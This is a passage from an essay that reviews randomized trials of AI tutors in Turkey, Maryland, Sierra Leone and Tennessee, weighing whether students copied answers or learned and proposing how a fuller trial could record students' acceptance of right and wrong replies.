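The matched problems help separate the two kinds of harm. During practice, GPT Base students scored an estimated 36 points higher (out of 100) than the textbook group on problems that the model always got right, and 9 points lower on problems where it always made a logical error. The model's logical errors made no significant difference to scores on the matching exam problems, where students should have done especially badly if they had absorbed its faulty reasoning.

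Bastani and colleagues conclude that students mainly copied GPT Base's answers without taking in the reasoning. They point out that arithmetic errors lowered practice scores about as much as logical errors did, although careful readers should have caught more of the arithmetic errors. The chat records fit this conclusion, since most conversations included a bare request for the answer or a copy of the question.

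The statistics are less decisive than this conclusion suggests. When GPT Base never got a practice problem wrong, its students scored an estimated 3.5 points lower than the textbook group on the matching exam problem, but the margin of error was about 5 points either way, so there may have been no harm at all. The same estimates imply that, at the model's average error rates, its mistakes lowered scores by about another 2 points. Copying may therefore account for about two-thirds of the harm, but the split is uncertain.

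The results for GPT Tutor don't settle the matter, because it differed from GPT Base both in having the right solutions and in withholding them. The trial lacked a group whose tutor had the right solutions and gave them to anyone who asked. That group would have been closest to Ruth's situation, and to that of most students today, since a current model would get far more of these problems right than GPT Base did.

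### A chatbot that few students opened

*The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of a chatbot with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors at the University of Maryland in autumn 2025. Barshay (2026) reports in *Same researcher, opposite results* that the university's provost asked for the study before offering the chatbot to all 40,000 students. The researchers grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses, then randomly chose 15 of the 30 to add the chatbot to their course websites. The chatbot was roughly ChatGPT with instructions to draw on the course materials.

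When sections of the same course were compared, access to the chatbot lowered final grades by 0.37 *standard deviations*, a unit based on how spread out the grades are. That would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 36th percentile. Activity on the course website fell by 0.90 standard deviations. The estimated loss in grades was larger for students who were the first in their family to attend university. Liu and colleagues suggest that students may have used the chatbot in place of other ways of studying. Another version of the paper, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, gives the fall in grades across all courses as 0.29 standard deviations, which is not statistically significant by the usual standard.

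These effects are very large for a chatbot that few students used. Bartanen (2026) points out in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* that only about 15% of the students with access ever opened it, and about 40% of those had a single session. If the whole effect on grades came from using the chatbot, and usage was similar in the courses compared, the average user's grade would have fallen by about 2.5 standard deviations, enough to move a middling student into the bottom 1% of the class. A session or two with even a terrible chatbot is unlikely to lower grades that much.

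The chatbot might have affected students who never opened it, for example if some took its presence on the course website as permission to use other AI tools. But chance differences between instructors could also explain much of the result. Each group had only 15 instructors, and the comparisons within a course had fewer, so a few strict markers in the chatbot group could have lowered its average. The Turkish researchers avoided part of this problem by hiring independent graders.

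We can also learn little about tutoring from the trial, because the chatbot gave direct answers by default and only two instructors had it set to its more guiding "tutor mode" at the end of the term. Ruth's university could reasonably take the result as a warning that adding a chatbot to a course website may not help anyone, but the result is weak evidence that a student who uses one will get a lower grade.

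### Lessons planned around Gemini

The clearest gain comes from a trial in Sierra Leone, reported in Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026). The trial included 1,763 students in 48 junior secondary maths classes, and half the classes in each school and grade were randomly assigned to use Google's Gemini. For eight weeks, teachers were to build two of their four weekly lessons around Gemini's Guided Learning feature, which mostly gives students questions instead of solutions. The teacher introduced the topic, pairs of students worked through it with Gemini on a shared device, and the class then discussed what they had learned. Unlike the tutors in the British LearnLM trial, the teachers did not approve each message.

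Students in the Gemini classes scored 0.26 standard deviations higher on a maths test at the end (95% interval 0.03 to 0.49), enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to the 60th. The report also equates the gain to 1.2 to 1.7 extra years of progress. The number of years is large because it is based on typical progress in low- and middle-income countries, where these figures imply that an ordinary year adds only about 0.15 to 0.22 standard deviations.

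Students who were already good at maths gained most. The report's estimates imply a gain of about 0.45 standard deviations for a student who started one standard deviation above average, and only about 0.06 for one who started one standard deviation below. Google and Fab AI suspect that weaker students were held back by low motivation and poor reading and digital skills.

These students used AI very differently from the Turkish students with GPT Base. They focused on getting direct answers in only 5% of conversations, and Gemini gave a direct solution in about 2% of its messages. We can't tell how much of this was due to Gemini's design and how much to having a partner at the same screen and a teacher in the room.

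The same difficulty affects the main result, because the other classes had their usual maths lessons. The trial therefore measured the combined effect of Gemini, pair work, specially planned lessons, class discussion and the novelty of the devices. Google and Fab AI acknowledge this, calling the intervention an integrated approach in which teachers were essential. Google also had an interest in a good result. The researchers reduced that problem by registering their plans in advance and hiring an outside organisation, Oxford MeasurEd, to write, run and score the tests.

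### A tutor one click away

Pupils in a Tennessee trial mostly ignored an AI tutor that didn't give them answers. The trial, reported in *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026), followed 18 middle schools for two years. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to use Khan Academy, an online practice site, during daily remedial maths sessions. Khanmigo, the site's AI tutor, was available beside every exercise. The other grades had their usual remedial lessons, often with other practice software.

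Pupils in the chosen grades gained about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 52nd or 53rd. The gain is small, but the tutor cost only roughly $15 per pupil per year. Each hour of practice raised scores by about 0.007 standard deviations. An earlier non-randomised study of Khan Academy without AI found a gain per hour of about 0.005 on average and nearly 0.009 in the classrooms that used their practice time best. The practice could therefore account for the entire gain, without any contribution from the AI.

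Message records from the second year make this more likely. Although 96% of pupils had tried Khanmigo, the typical pupil wrote to it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Of their messages, 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The most common kind (39%) was a bare answer to one of Khanmigo's questions. In January 2026, Khan Academy set the tutor to open automatically when an exercise loaded, but pupils didn't write to it noticeably more.

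Comparing pupils who used a tutor with those who didn't doesn't reliably solve the problem of low use, because the two groups may differ in other ways. Barshay describes an Arizona study in which pupils who solved at least two problems a week with an AI tutor called Goblins scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar pupils who used it less or not at all. The pupils who used it more may have been more willing to practise maths, and so might have done better even without Goblins.

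Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) isolated the tutor's effect better in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*. They randomly gave more than 6,000 pupils in the same Tennessee district the same practice software with or without AI. Some pupils also had to get three questions in a row right before they could move on. Under that rule, a pupil who gets help from the tutor with one question must still solve the next, so relying on the tutor does little to help her move on.

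Pupils with AI worked more slowly and attempted fewer questions, but after a mistake they were more likely to get their next attempt right. All the pupils took a short test a week later. Among those who had needed to get three right answers in a row, pupils with AI scored about 3 percentage points higher on the first type of exercise they had practised. They did no better on the corresponding question from a topic they hadn't practised. The gain was only marginally significant, but this trial was a more direct test of what an AI tutor adds than the larger trial.

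### Justified answers and poor practice

Even when Ruth is justified in believing an answer, whether she was right to ask for it depends on what she can do later without the tutor. A more accurate tutor gives her better reason to believe its answers, but she still loses practice if she copies them. On Bastani and colleagues' central estimate, GPT Base's users would still have done slightly worse in the exam if it had been right every time.

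Learners can also improve with feedback they should not believe. In the maths experiment by Steinbach and her colleagues, learners whose feedback was always wrong improved more than learners who got no feedback.

A student who relies on a tutor usually also believes that it is helping her learn, and she needs separate grounds for that belief. Her practice marks are poor evidence. In the Turkish trial, they rose both for the GPT Base group, who went on to do worse in the exam, and for the GPT Tutor group, who did no better. Students' impressions were also misleading. The GPT Base group didn't think they had learned less, and the GPT Tutor group thought they had done significantly better in the exam. Ruth could therefore have excellent grounds for trusting all 40 answers and almost none for thinking that she is learning about circuits. Trying a new problem the next day without the tutor would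 tell her more about whether she is learning.

A rule against asking freely for help would go too far, though. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) randomly assigned 334 university students preparing for an exam to a textbook alone, a textbook with an AI tutor available only after they had read on their own, or a textbook with an AI tutor available throughout. Access to a tutor raised test scores by 0.23 standard deviations, and students with unrestricted access did significantly better than those who had to read first. This may be because students studying a textbook mostly want explanations and get less immediate benefit from copying answers than students with problems to hand in.

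### What a fuller trial would record

The trials in Turkey, Maryland, Sierra Leone and Tennessee varied access to a tutor and compared average results. None recorded, reply by reply, whether students accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones. The Turkish trial came closest, but its researchers measured GPT Base's accuracy by asking it the questions again, not by marking the replies students had received. A student can also copy an answer without believing it.

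The table uses invented results for two classes to show why this matters. Each class receives 100 replies from a tutor, 90 of them correct, and later takes a test without help on questions matching those the tutor answered. Students with no tutor score 60% on the same test.

| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Right replies accepted | 88 of 90 | 88 of 90 |
| Wrong replies accepted | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
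| Test score where the tutor had been right | 60% | 55% |
| Test score where the tutor had been wrong | 15% | 60% |
| Overall test score | 55.5% | 55.5% |

The tutor lowered learning by the same amount in both classes, but for different reasons. Class A learned as much as students with no tutor except where the tutor misled them, so a more accurate tutor or better checking would solve its problem. Students in Class B judged the tutor's answers almost perfectly but still learned less from the correct ones, so they would need a tutor that made them do more of the work, not a more accurate one. A trial that varied only access would produce only the last row, which doesn't show this difference.

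To tell such classes apart, researchers would have to record four things about each question:

- the student's own answer, and how sure she was of it, before she saw the reply
- whether the reply was right, in the judgement of someone who knows the subject
- whether she accepted the reply, rejected it or checked it elsewhere
- how she did on a matching question without help, both that day and some weeks later

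Existing studies have done parts of this. The Turkish trial had matching questions, and the second Tennessee experiment recorded what pupils did after each mistake and tested them a week later. In *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors*, Neagu, Wong and colleagues (2026) scored 9,490 tutoring chats turn by turn for how much guidance the tutor offered and how much of it the student took up. In real courses, students often ignored the guidance and pursued their own aims, which the researchers argue isn't necessarily bad for them. Similar scoring could record whether a student accepted an answer, if someone also marked the answer right or wrong.

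Asking students to commit to an answer before each of the tutor's replies would change how they learn, so researchers should require it only for a random selection of questions. They should also randomly vary whether the tutor gives answers or hints, while keeping its accuracy the same, because the Turkish trial lacked that comparison.

The trial would have to be fairly large, because a good tutor makes few mistakes. If 5% of replies were wrong and each student asked 20 questions, the average student would get one wrong reply. With 400 students, the researchers would have about 400 wrong replies, enough to estimate how often students accept them to within about 5 percentage points. They could use fewer students if they planted some errors, as Li and her colleagues did in their statistics chatbot, but they would have to correct those errors before the students took an exam that counted.
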